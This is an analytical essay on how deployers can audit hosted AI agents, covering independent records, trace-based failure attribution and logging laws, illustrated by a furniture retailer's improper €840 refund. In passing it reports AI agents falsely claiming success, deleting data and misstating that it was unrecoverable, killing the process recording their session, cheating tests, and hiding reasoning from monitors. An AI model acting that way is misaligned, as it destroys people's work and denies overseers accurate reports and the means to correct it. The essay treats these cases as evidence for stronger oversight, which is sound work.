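*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) formalizes the problem of missing entries in a short proof about claims such as "a manager approves every large refund". Before an auditor can check such a claim, somebody must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. The claim "our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so an auditor couldn't check it even with complete logs.

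A claim that every action followed a policy can then receive one of three verdicts:

- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one real action broke the policy. If the breach is a missing approval, the log of approvals must be complete for that period.
- **Supported:** there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action, and each action complied.
- **Undecidable:** the records establish neither, and the auditor names the record that is missing.

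For the proof, Zhao and colleagues assume that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, which makes it a milder adversary than the one in *Hearsay*. In one afternoon, the agent at the furniture retailer might issue three properly approved refunds, all listed in the vendor's log. Or it might issue those three and a fourth that nobody approved, which the log omits. An auditor who reads only the vendor's log sees the same entries in both cases and must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

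Signatures and hash chains don't change this. The three entries are genuine whether or not the fourth refund happened, so their signatures and hashes are valid either way. To support the claim, the auditor needs a record that someone other than the vendor wrote and that would have been different if the fourth refund had happened.

A breach is easier to prove than compliance. The vendor's trace shows the €840 refund, and if the retailer's complete approval log has no entry for it, the vendor's claim is false even if other records are missing. A vendor's log can therefore help disprove the vendor's claim but can't prove it alone.

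The proof sets a strict standard, since a verdict must be right in every situation that fits the records. Financial auditors accept less than certainty, and they use sampling and judgments of importance, which Zhao and colleagues leave out. A retailer might sensibly trust a vendor because its log has matched the bank statement for two years, but the retailer needed a second record, the bank statement, to establish that.

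Article 12 of the AI Act requires some systems to be able to keep logs, but it doesn't require anyone other than the vendor to keep a separate record. Zhao and colleagues advise buyers to ask vendors who writes each record and whether the buyer or its auditor can obtain it.

### Matching the trace against the payment log

Suppose the retailer wants to check whether a manager approved every refund above €200 that the agent issued between 14:00 and 15:00 on the day of the sofa complaint. It has the vendor's trace and its own payment and approval logs.

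| Order | Payment log | Vendor's trace | Approval log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5117 | €840 at 14:02:18 | Refund of €840 | None | Broke the policy |
| 5122 | €60 at 14:19:40 | Refund of €60 | Not needed | Complied |
| 5098 | €310 at 14:31:05 | No entry | None | Undecidable |
| 5130 | €150 at 14:47:52 | Refund of €150 | Not needed | Complied |

The retailer first checks whether each payment in the payment log appears in the trace. The totals differ, at €1,360 in the payment log and €1,050 in the trace, because the trace is missing €310 for order 5098. The retailer then checks whether each refund in the trace appears in the payment log. All three do, so the trace contains no refund that did not happen. An unmatched refund in the trace might mean that a payment had failed or that the entry was false.

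Order 5117 alone is enough to contradict the claim. For order 5098, the agent may have paid the €310 refund by a route that the harness doesn't log, the harness may have lost the entry, or an employee may have issued the refund from the account the agent uses. The retailer can't tell which from these records, so it would be a mistake to report a second breach by the agent.

If the agent had its own credentials for the payment system, the retailer could rule out the employee. The €310 would then be a second breach, and the vendor's trace would be demonstrably incomplete. Many businesses don't give agents their own credentials. According to figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, and 45.6% run them on shared access keys.

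Even separate credentials may not show which job a payment belonged to. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves that the same ordinary logs can fit two different accounts of which instruction led to which action. If the retailer's agent was answering complaints and also working through a list of goodwill refunds, the €310 could belong to either job. The remedy is to attach an identifier for the instruction when the agent acts, because nobody can reliably work out the instruction later from the timestamps.

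Matching also confirms much less about causes than about payments, because every payment in the table would be the same even if the vendor's trace had shown a hand-off that included the €200 limit.

The vendor may fairly point out that the retailer is also an interested party and controls both the payment log and the approval log. In a serious dispute, the payment company's record would be better, because neither side can change it.

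### Records that the vendor does not control

| Record | Who writes it | What it could show about the refund | What it misses in a hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Retailer or its monitor | The refund request, before any money moves | The hand-off, and any payment that takes another route |
| Logs of the systems acted on | Retailer or payment company | Amount, time and account used | The cause, and which agent acted if several share an account |
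| Signed receipts | Payment company | That it received a particular request | Every step that reaches no outside service |
| Attested hardware | Chip maker or cloud company | That a particular program ran unaltered | Agents that the vendor runs elsewhere |

A gateway keeps a clean record of tool calls, and the retailer can set it to block payments as well as log them. Mishra and Sharad, who work for the log-analysis company Splunk, distinguish mandatory routing from "best-effort" routing. If every payment has to pass through the gateway, a missing entry shows that no payment happened. If some payments can bypass it, the retailer has to treat the other routes as unknown. With a hosted agent, the retailer can make routing mandatory for its own payment system by refusing requests that don't come through the gateway, but it can't do this for an account that the vendor holds with a payment company.

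**Logs of the systems the agent acts on** are the cheapest option because they mostly exist already. The retailer doesn't need a new legal right to read its own payment log or bank statement. But engineers designed these logs to record orders and payments, so they may have no field for the agent, the run or the instruction. A vendor could fix much of this by including the trace identifier in each request it sends, and a law could require that at little cost.

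*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes Sello, a system for agents that run on somebody else's servers. When an agent calls a service, the service writes a receipt, signs it with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. The owner later finds the receipts through the token that gave the agent access. Neither the agent nor the company running it has the service's key, so neither can forge a receipt. Making a receipt took about half a millisecond of computing time.

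A Sello receipt contains only a fingerprint of the request. The retailer could compute the fingerprint of "order 5117, €840" from the vendor's trace and check whether it matches what the payment company received. But receipts can't cover a step that reaches no service, such as the hand-off. A service could also collude with the vendor to issue false receipts, and whoever runs the public log could withhold some receipts. The biggest obstacle is that services have no reason to take part. Figuera put adoption in 2026 at zero, so for now the retailer's nearest equivalent is the payment company's ordinary confirmation.

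**Attested hardware** is the only option in the table that checks anything inside the vendor's servers. A special chip, or a protected area of a cloud computer, takes a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the result. An outsider compares that fingerprint with the one for the software the vendor promised to run. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) extends the method to a whole hosted agent, including the software that coordinates the work, the agent's code, the models and the user's inputs.

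Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, explains that an ordinary signed log needs this support because the software that signs it is the same software whose trustworthiness is in doubt. In a small trial, attestation detected a swapped model and rejected a forged outcome, but the trial used an emulated chip and a made-up agent record. Sokolov also notes that the method shifts trust to the hardware maker and whoever checks the statements. Even a perfect attestation would not show that anyone had authorised the €840.

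A vendor can use attestation without revealing its agent's design. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran a public safety filter and a private agent together in a protected area of an Amazon server. Users could verify that the filter had run on a response without seeing the agent's instructions. Responses took about a third longer on average, and the server cost roughly $140 a month instead of $8. Jin and colleagues warn that this is not proof of safety, because the filter can make mistakes and a malicious developer can fool it.

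The same arrangement could probably be used with a public logging program instead of the filter. The retailer would then know that a logger it had inspected was recording the service agent's messages, including the hand-off, while the vendor's instructions stayed secret. This would be the closest thing to an independent record of what went wrong, although nobody appears to have tested it on a commercial customer-service agent. It would still not explain order 5098 if the vendor had sent that refund from another copy of the agent outside the protected area. The retailer would need the payment log to discover that.

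### Bills for hidden reasoning

Some AI companies bill by the token for reasoning that customers never see, so customers have to trust the company's count. The hidden tokens can outnumber those in the answer by more than ten to one. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a single test run of OpenAI's o3 model that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772.

Sun and colleagues designed an audit that would check the bill without revealing the reasoning:

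1. The AI company converts each hidden token, and the block of text around it, into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It uses conversion software that the auditor has chosen.
2. It combines the fingerprints of these lists into a tree, a branching version of the hash chain, and gives the auditor the single fingerprint at the top.
3. The auditor asks for a random sample of the lists and checks that they fit the tree.
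4. The auditor's software then estimates whether the sampled text belongs with the reasoning around it and with the final answer, in case the company has padded the bill with filler.

In tests, the audit detected up to 94.7% of inflated bills. It was less reliable for small overcharges, with about a 40% chance of detecting them when fabricated tokens made up 10% of the total.

The design has the same weakness as a hash chain on a vendor's log. The audited company produces the token lists and builds the tree, so the tree shows that the company has not changed its submission since, but not that the model generated those tokens. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest company can report inflated token counts and still pass audits that rest on its own evidence.

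Billing is in one way harder to check than the refund. A payment leaves a record at a bank, but hidden reasoning leaves none outside the company that runs the model, so there is no second log to compare. Attested hardware could in principle count the tokens. If the retailer's vendor buys its model from another company and passes on the charges, the supplier's invoice can also help check the vendor's bill, but not the supplier's own count. The retailer could avoid the problem by paying a fixed price for each complaint the agent handles, since it can count those in its own records.

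## Whether traces help deployers find and explain failures

Even a genuine and complete trace is useful only if somebody can read it correctly. The retailer might read one to notice a bad refund while the agent is still working, to find out afterwards why it happened, or to convince the vendor or a court. A trace can be good enough for one of these purposes but not another.

### Noticing a bad refund

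One experiment resembles the refund case. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written procedure that included checking that an order was eligible before refunding it. A scripted agent produced 100 correct runs. Mohammadi then made 300 faulty runs, each by changing one step in a correct run, for example by skipping the eligibility check or refunding an unauthorised amount. A fairly small language model judged which runs were faulty.

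Four of the six kinds of fault left the reply to the customer unchanged. When the judge saw only the request and the reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the fault. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it was not distinguishing faulty runs from correct ones. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. Part of the gain came from the instructions, because the judge did about two-thirds as well when it was given every step but asked only about the reply.

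This is good evidence that traces help with detection, although a monitor may not need the whole trace. Eight fixed rules, which used no language model, caught every unauthorised amount and skipped check without a false alarm. They used only the request, the tool calls and the results of those calls. Neither the rules nor the judge reliably caught invented promises in the reply. The faults were also planted, and real ones are messier.

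An agent's own report of success is a poor substitute for a trace. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs of simulated customer-service tasks and found that the agent's closing message claimed success in 616 of them (35.6%). Harm can also occur in a run that succeeds. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. The automatic test scored the run as solved, and only the trace showed the loss. Another agent killed the process that was recording its session, so even a trace can stop when it is needed.

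Mohammadi's judge read finished runs, but catching a mistake as it happens is harder. In tests on AFTraj, a collection of failed runs, a judge reads one turn at a time and must flag the turn where something first goes wrong. Xu and Gao (2026) found in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each flagged the right turn in 54.5% of the naturally occurring failures. A late warning can still limit the damage on a long job, but not on a refund that takes seconds.

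### Locating the faulty step

Benchmarks for diagnosing agents' failures appeared in 2025. Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. The task is to identify which agent was responsible and at which step it made the decisive error. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had people annotate the errors in 148 long traces. The best model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%.

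Results on Who&When have improved a great deal. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used information from which earlier ones. The model then traces each suspicious step back to its sources and forward to its effects before choosing the one that caused the failure. This method identified the exact step in 52.7% of the failures. With the same underlying model, the best of seven rival methods identified it in 43.5%, and giving the model the whole trace at once identified it in 17.9%.

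Newer benchmarks use longer or fuller records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) records everything each agent received as well as what it produced. Runs in Traverse, Rahman and colleagues' benchmark, average about 30 steps. The failed runs in *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) average 156 steps, and the agents typically continued for another 48 steps after the original error.

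| Benchmark | Failed runs | Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | Early method, as quoted by Chen and colleagues | 51–54% | 13–14% |
| Who&When | 184 | Deng and colleagues' dependency map | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues | 220 | Reading the full trace, then re-running parts of it | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Traverse, software | 306 | Strongest of six general-purpose models | – | 26.8% |
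| Traverse, computer use | 541 | Strongest of six general-purpose models | – | 32.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | Zhang and colleagues' own method | 51.1% | 24.1% |

Deng and colleagues also report a score of 80.3% on part of a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, but that score is a poor guide to performance on real failures. The benchmark's makers created each failure by injecting an error into a run, and Xu and Gao found that the injection leaves clues. In one part of the benchmark, the agent's reasoning text stopped at the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning text identified the faulty step 99.7% of the time, without using what the text said.

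Some of the low scores reflect how hard the question is. Pairs of human annotators in Zhang and colleagues' study agreed on the exact step only 40.3% of the time. People would probably disagree about the refund too. The service agent left out the limit, the payments agent didn't look for an approval, and the payment tool accepted the request. Someone could reasonably call any of these the decisive error.

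The retailer's case is easier than most of these in other ways, because its trace has seven rows and the retailer already knows which rule the refund broke. The long benchmarks are a better guide for a company whose agent spent a day changing software. To decide whom to claim against, the retailer mainly needs to know whose component failed, and methods are better at identifying the responsible agent than the exact step. But always blaming the role most often at fault in each source would have scored 40.3% at identifying the agent on LongRCA Bench, so 51.1% is a modest improvement.

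### Which fields make the difference

Chen and colleagues removed fields from their traces and measured how well the same method, a model that searches the trace, could still find the fault.

| What the model could read | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| No description of the system (task, agents' instructions, design) | 57% | 23% |
| No record of what each agent received | 56% | 19% |
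| Neither, so only what each agent produced | 54% | 17% |

The record of what each agent received helps most in finding the step that failed. With only the outputs, the retailer would see that the hand-off included no limit but couldn't tell whether the service agent had received the refund policy. The record would suggest a faulty search if the policy never reached the agent, or a faulty hand-off if the agent read the policy but left it out.

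This result counts against the term of the specimen rule above that lets the vendor withhold its standing instructions. Removing the description that contained those instructions lowered performance by seven percentage points, though the experiment didn't remove the instructions separately. A compromise would let a third-party monitor read the instructions in confidence and tell the retailer only whether they explain the fault.

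### Whether stated reasoning explains an action

Monitors often do better when they can read a model's reasoning. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that seeing the reasoning helped when an agent revealed a hidden task there but left no sign of it in its tool calls. In a 2025 OpenAI study by Baker and colleagues, a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning caught 95% of the runs in which the agent cheated on its tests, while one that saw only actions and outputs caught 60%. Xu and Gao found a larger effect when they removed the reasoning, which cut three judges' accuracy from about 57% to between 11% and 15%. That result exaggerates the usual value of reasoning, because the injected errors appeared in the reasoning itself.

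But a model's reasoning doesn't always mention what drove its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both models are old, and the questions were easy enough that a model could use a hint without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind researchers argued the same year that reasoning is harder to disguise when a task is too difficult to do without it. The experiments on scheming still relied mainly on actions, because reasoning may be missing or unfaithful.

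An agent's explanation after the fact deserves even less trust. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin and then told him he couldn't restore it, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

The retailer could use the service agent's reasoning to find leads. If the agent had written that it was dropping the policy to keep the hand-off short, the retailer could ask whether the vendor had instructed it to. If the agent never mentioned the limit in its reasoning, the retailer could conclude very little. This supports giving reasoning a lower priority than tool calls and inputs in a right of access, as the specimen rule does. It also supports requiring vendors to keep the full reasoning for an auditor, since a summary may omit the one revealing sentence.

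### Proving the cause

A convincing reading of a trace can still be wrong about what caused the failure. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* by restarting a coding agent from points within 47 of its own failed runs. They restarted it many times from each point, about 331 times per run across all points, and measured how often it succeeded. If the agent usually succeeds when restarted after step 20 but almost never after step 21, then step 21 caused the failure.

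Four models had also read the same runs and named the first mistake in each. Of their 188 answers, only seven named the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. The researchers tested 95 of the labelled steps directly, and at 64 of them the chance of success did not fall. A human annotator did only a little better, as the chance did not fall at five of the ten steps tested. The readers may have found real mistakes, but most didn't decide the outcome. Two GPT-6 models also reported mistakes in eight of ten runs that had succeeded.

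Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should have evidence from this kind of test. The method is to restore a saved state, change only the suspected cause and let the agent continue. For the refund, it might go like this:

1. The vendor restores the system to its state just before 14:02:15, with a dummy payment tool.
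2. It runs the payments agent 50 times with the original hand-off.
3. It adds "limit €200" to the hand-off and runs the agent another 50 times.
4. If the agent pays €840 almost every time in the first set and hardly ever in the second, the missing limit caused the overpayment. If it pays €840 in both, the payments agent would have ignored the limit anyway.

A system restored from a saved state may not repeat the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random. Restored copies of each state behaved identically to one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools' failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The saved files had left out the system's position in its sequence of random numbers. Exact repetition may be impossible with a hosted model, in which case the vendor would have to compare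 many runs of each version.

A deployer that runs its own harness can do such tests itself. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes software that lets a user branch off from any earlier action of a coding agent and compare the two versions. If the vendor hosts the agent, only the vendor can restore the system to an earlier state, so a right to records would not let the deployer run these tests. A statute could require the vendor to run the test on request, with the retailer's monitor running.

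The retailer may not need proof this strong. English and American courts generally decide civil cases on what is more likely than not, and a trace in which the limit disappears at the hand-off might well persuade a court. A re-run would be worth the trouble for a claim over four hundred refunds. No method helps if the records don't exist. Microsoft could not establish how hackers had stolen its key because it didn't have the records.

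### On whose authority the agent acted

A dispute can also depend on whether anyone authorised the payment. Like the €310 refund earlier, the €840 payment could be part of either the agent's work on complaints or its list of goodwill refunds. If a director had approved goodwill refunds of up to €1,000, the payment would be within the limit for goodwill refunds but not for complaints.

Ordinary logs may not settle this. Mishra and Sharad explain that a trace links steps that caused one another, but authority follows a different pattern. One job can produce several unconnected traces when the agent retries a step or hands work to an agent on another company's system. One trace can also contain work from two jobs. A session number doesn't solve the problem, because a retry may start a new session and a second agent often has its own.

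In their simulations, grouping actions by trace recovered a median of 6% of a job's actions when the agent used several tools in parallel, and 4% when it retried often. The researchers designed both workloads to be difficult. In another workload, where each job happened to produce a single connected trace, the same method recovered a median of 100%.

In their view, a single identifier for the instruction is not enough. For the refund, the fields they propose might look like this:

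| Field | Example | What it would tell the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Job identifier | J-14, "answer complaints, up to €200" | Which instruction the payment belongs to |
| Parent job | J-14-2, created from J-14 at the hand-off | How the payments agent got its authority |
| Person responsible | Customer-service manager, logged in | Who gave the instruction |
| Agent and copy | Payments agent, copy 3 | Which running program acted |
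| Shared action name | "Write", order 5117 | How to match records from different suppliers |

A gateway should assign and check these identifiers, because a faulty agent could otherwise attach a payment to the wrong job. When an identifier is missing, the record should show "unknown", so that nobody mistakes a gap in the log for an unauthorized action. OpenTelemetry can carry a job identifier but has no rules for who creates it or how a second agent inherits it. In a small trial, the extra fields added 247 bytes to each record and almost no delay.

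The fields would show only which job the payment belonged to. The retailer would still need the policy to know that €840 was too much, and the prompts to know whether a malicious message had misled the agent.

### Who reads the records

People often miss errors even when they have a trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people who checked a web-browsing agent's work. In the first, participants using an ordinary trace missed small errors that spoiled the result. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the browser showed only two. A redesigned display later helped people find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to their accuracy, and when they missed an error with it, they were more confident that the agent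 was right. Every group had some form of trace, so the studies can't show whether people would have done better or worse without one.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people who supervised a coding agent, similarly found that participants were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure. Some made only generic checks, and some saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

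Many organisations probably look at only a fraction of what they record. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight of agents as spot-checking rather than full review. LangChain, which sells tracing software, surveyed more than 1,300 people working on agents in late 2025. It reported that 62% could inspect individual steps and tool calls, but that figure doesn't show whether they do.

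Critics of a right to telemetry can therefore argue that it would create false assurance. A shop might relax its other checks because it has logs, even if nobody reads them. It might also trust the agent more after skimming a trace that looks reasonable. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed sensible.

Supporters can reply that software or a specialist can do most of the reading. The State Department caught Storm-0558 through an alarm rule its staff had written, without anyone reading every entry. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, that located first mistakes better than the much larger general-purpose models they compared it with. Training on labelled traces can evidently make up for size, and a monitoring firm with many customers could afford that training.

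False alarms are the main weakness of this reply. Mohammadi's step-reading judge flagged none of 100 correct runs, but a sample that small can't rule out a true rate of up to 3.6%. For the vendor in the earlier examples, with 10,000 runs a day and one bad refund in 2,000, that rate would mean about 360 false alarms a day alongside five real faults. A smaller model in the same experiment flagged every correct run. For refunds, fixed rules on amounts and approvals would avoid most false alarms. For faults that take judgement to detect, such as a misleading promise, somebody has to test the monitor on the deployer's own traces and adjust it until the alarms are worth answering. A specialist can do that for hundreds of shops, but only if the shops' vendors release the traces.

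## What mandatory records achieved in other industries

A legislature could require vendors to release traces, and several industries already have similar rules. The evidence from those industries consists of case studies, which are less rigorous than the experiment on Gujarat's pollution auditors, but they show who reads mandatory records, who pays for them and how people respond to badly drafted rules.

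### Logs for card payments, hospitals and US agencies

Visa, Mastercard and other card companies set up the PCI Security Standards Council to write security rules for businesses that handle card numbers. Contracts with banks and card companies bind those businesses to the rules. Under Requirement 10 of the council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), each log entry must identify who acted, what they did, when, from where, on what data and whether it worked. The log must also record every time somebody starts, stops or pauses it, so an intruder who switches it off should leave evidence.

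The US health privacy rules are much vaguer. 45 CFR 164.312(b), in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, is a single sentence that requires organisations to "record and examine activity" in systems containing electronic health information, without listing the fields they must record.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued a third set of rules, memorandum M-21-31, in 2021, after hackers entered federal agencies through SolarWinds network software. The rules applied to the agencies' own systems and to those that cloud companies host for them.

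| Rule | Who must record | Who may read | How it protects sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payments | Businesses that handle card data, and their service providers | Staff who need the logs for their jobs; customers of some shared services | Each customer sees only its own logs |
| Health privacy | Hospitals, insurers and contractors that handle patients' data | The organisation itself, and the regulator when it investigates | The same safeguards as for patients' records |
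| Federal agencies | Civilian agencies, including for systems that contractors run | The agency's security centre; federal investigators after an attack | Other laws can restrict what investigators see |

In all three cases, the operator of the system pays for the records, and its customers mostly have no access to them. A patient, for example, cannot use the audit provision to find out who opened their file. In 2011, the US health department proposed giving patients a report of everyone who had viewed their electronic records. Hospitals objected that their systems could not easily produce such a report and that few patients would ask for it. In 2018, the department said it intended to withdraw the proposal.

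One exception in the card rules comes close to a right to telemetry. An appendix requires companies that host many customers on shared systems to turn on logging for each customer by default and to tell the customer where the logs are. The PCI Security Standards Council explains that logs are invaluable for investigating a breach and that "customers therefore need to have access to these logs". The hosting company must also promptly help a customer's investigators.

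The furniture retailer would probably not benefit, though. The PCI Security Standards Council's *To which types of service providers does PCI DSS Appendix A1* limits the appendix to services whose customers manage their own part of the system. It excludes suppliers that offer one common platform and manage all access and infrastructure, as most suppliers of hosted agents do. So the customers with the least control over a system also have the weakest claim to its logs. Even for a customer the appendix covered, records of who had touched card data would not show why an agent refunded €840.

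### What the logging rules achieved

It is hard to tell how many card thefts the rules have prevented. Verizon reported in 2015 that none of the companies whose breaches it had investigated over the previous ten years had been fully complying with the card rules at the time. This is weak evidence that the rules prevent theft, because an investigator who knows a breach happened will usually find some rule the company had broken.

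Failures to read the records are easier to document. In late 2013, hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target, which had passed an assessment under the card rules two months earlier. Target's security software had raised alarms, but its staff did not act on them in time. In 2017, Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital group, paid $5.5 million to settle a case in which somebody had used a former employee's login for a year to view patients' data. The group had not regularly reviewed its records of who used the system.

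The card rules now require businesses to review their most important logs at least once a day and, since March 2025, to use automated tools to do it. Businesses must keep logs for 12 months, with the latest three immediately available, according to Microsoft's guide to the standard. The specimen rule above doesn't require anyone to read the records. That seems right for a furniture shop, but a law covering agents that handle patients or large payments might reasonably add such a requirement.

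The federal memorandum is the clearest warning about asking for too much. It set four tiers of logging, 0 to 3, and required agencies to reach tier 3 by August 2023. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Cybersecurity* (2023) that only three of 23 agencies had done so. Another three were at tier 1, and 17 were at tier 0, defined in the memorandum as "not effective".

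The scoring made this look worse than it was, because an agency stayed at tier 0 until all its systems met the tier 1 requirements. An official at one such agency told GAO that it was 98% of the way to meeting them. But officials at 17 agencies cited funding or resource problems. One agency estimated that it would need more than nine years without extra money for contractors, and another expected to have to triple the size of the team responsible. As of May 2026, all 19 of GAO's logging recommendations to individual agencies were still open.

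That month the budget office abandoned the memorandum. *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026) said the memorandum had improved agencies' basic abilities, but that keeping "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility" had proved impractical and too expensive for most of them. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) adds that agencies needed advanced tools to make sense of the data they collected.

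The old memorandum generally required agencies to keep 12 months of readily usable logs and another 18 months in cheaper storage. The new one requires six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. It mostly lists questions that the logs must help answer, such as who performed an operation and what data they changed, and each agency must plan how to collect those logs. Agencies will also report the percentage of their systems at each level, so an agency with 98% of its systems at a level will no longer get zero credit for them.

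An agent vendor's records already pass through one harness, so collecting them would be easier for the vendor than for a federal department, which may run hundreds of systems of different ages. The federal experience is more worrying for deployers, because much of the burden came from storing and analysing the records after they were collected. A statute that sent every trace to every deployer would repeat that mistake on a smaller scale. The specimen rule should avoid most of this burden by providing a feed of tool calls and supplying full traces only on request.

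### The EU Data Act

The EU Data Act (*Regulation (EU) 2023/2854*) goes much further than the logging rules in giving customers a right to records. It covers "connected products", such as cars, tractors and smart heating systems, and the digital services that make them work. Its main provisions have applied since 12 September 2025.

Suppose a farmer owns a tractor that sends engine data to its manufacturer. Under Article 4, the manufacturer must give the farmer the data on request, free of charge, in a common machine-readable format and at the same quality as its own copy. Where relevant and technically feasible, it must provide the data continuously and in real time. Under Article 5, the farmer can have the data sent to an independent mechanic. The manufacturer may charge the mechanic a reasonable fee, but if the mechanic's business is small or medium-sized, the fee can cover only the cost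 of making the data available.

The Data Act creates no general duty to record. A manufacturer must share only the data it can obtain without disproportionate effort, and it can design a product that never stores or transmits certain readings. It must tell buyers before they buy what data the product can generate and how they can get it. A telemetry law copied from the Act would therefore need a separate duty to keep logs, or a vendor could comply while recording very little.

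Trade secrets do not automatically defeat a request. The procedure works like this:

1. The manufacturer identifies which data are secret.
2. It agrees with the user on protective measures, such as a confidentiality agreement or restricted access.
3. If they cannot agree, or the user breaks the agreement, the manufacturer may withhold the secret data. It must explain why in writing and notify the regulator.
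4. In exceptional cases, it may refuse specific data despite the agreed measures if it can show that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage.
5. The user can complain to the regulator, or both sides can go to a certified dispute body, which has 90 days to decide. If the user wins there, the manufacturer pays the fees.

This procedure could apply to agents with few changes. The specimen rule lets a vendor withhold all of its standing instructions without giving a reason, while the Data Act's approach would require the vendor to justify each refusal. The Data Act also bars users and the third parties they choose from using the data to develop a competing connected product. Such a ban is hard to enforce, as is a ban on distillation. The exemption for small manufacturers would work poorly for agents because it would exempt many vendors.

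It is too early to say how well the Act works. The duty to design products so that users can access their data applies only to products put on the market after 12 September 2026. Some governments, including Germany's, had not finished appointing a regulator when the access rights began. Only two months later, the European Commission proposed amendments, which Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025) marks up against the original text. One would let manufacturers refuse to share trade secrets if there was a high risk of the data reaching countries with weaker legal protection. Vendors would probably seek a similar exception in any law on agents.

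#### Whether it reaches AI agents

The Data Act already covers some agents. It includes "virtual assistants", defined as software that handles requests and gives access to other services or controls connected products, but only where they interact with a connected product or its related service. Suppose the furniture retailer's agent also runs the heating in its warehouse and sets it to 35°C one night. The retailer would have a good claim to the commands the agent sent to the heating system, but a much weaker claim to the model's reasoning, because the Act excludes information that a company's proprietary algorithms derive from the raw data. The access right does not cover the agent's refunds, because they involve no connected product.

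Two other parts of the Act might help with refunds. Customers who leave a cloud service can take their "exportable data", which includes the inputs, outputs and associated metadata generated by their use of the service. If a hosted agent counts as a cloud service, the retailer could argue that this data includes its customers' messages and the agent's tool calls. But the vendor could exclude trade secrets. The right is also meant for customers who are switching, so a retailer that wanted to keep its agent could not easily use this right to investigate a fault.

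Article 13 protects businesses from unfair terms that another business imposes on them about data. The Act presumes a term unfair if it stops a business from getting a copy of data that the business provided or generated during the contract. A vendor might therefore be unable to enforce a standard term that denied the retailer its own customers' messages. It is less clear whether the retailer "generated" a hand-off between two of the vendor's agents. Even if an unfair term were struck out, the vendor would not have to build an export function that the contract never promised.

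### Car repair data in Massachusetts

Massachusetts has passed two laws on access to car data, with very different results. A 2013 law required manufacturers to sell independent garages, on fair terms, the diagnostic information and repair tools they already provided to dealers. It did not require them to disclose trade secrets. In January 2014, the industry agreed to offer the same access across the United States.

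The 2013 law largely left out telematics, the data that a car sends wirelessly to its manufacturer. In November 2020, about 75% of voters approved a ballot measure to include it. From model year 2022, manufacturers selling cars with telematics in the state had to provide an open platform, standardised across all their models. Owners could use it to get their car's mechanical data and share it with a garage. Manufacturers also could not make access to the car's diagnostic system depend on their permission, unless an independent body ran a common system for granting it.

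No such platform or body existed, and the first model year 2022 cars were due within months. A manufacturers' trade group sued that same month, arguing that the law conflicted with federal rules on vehicle safety and emissions and that the companies could not comply safely in time. The state held off enforcing the law during the case. Subaru and Kia switched off telematics on new cars sold to Massachusetts residents, so some owners lost features such as remote starting and emergency assistance without gaining any data.

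After the state said it would begin enforcement, the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA) told 22 manufacturers in June 2023 not to comply. It feared that hackers could use open remote access to control the steering or brakes of many cars at once. Two months later it accepted a compromise in which owners could get the data over a short-range connection such as Bluetooth, which an attacker could not use from far away. A federal judge ruled for the state in February 2025, and the manufacturers appealed.

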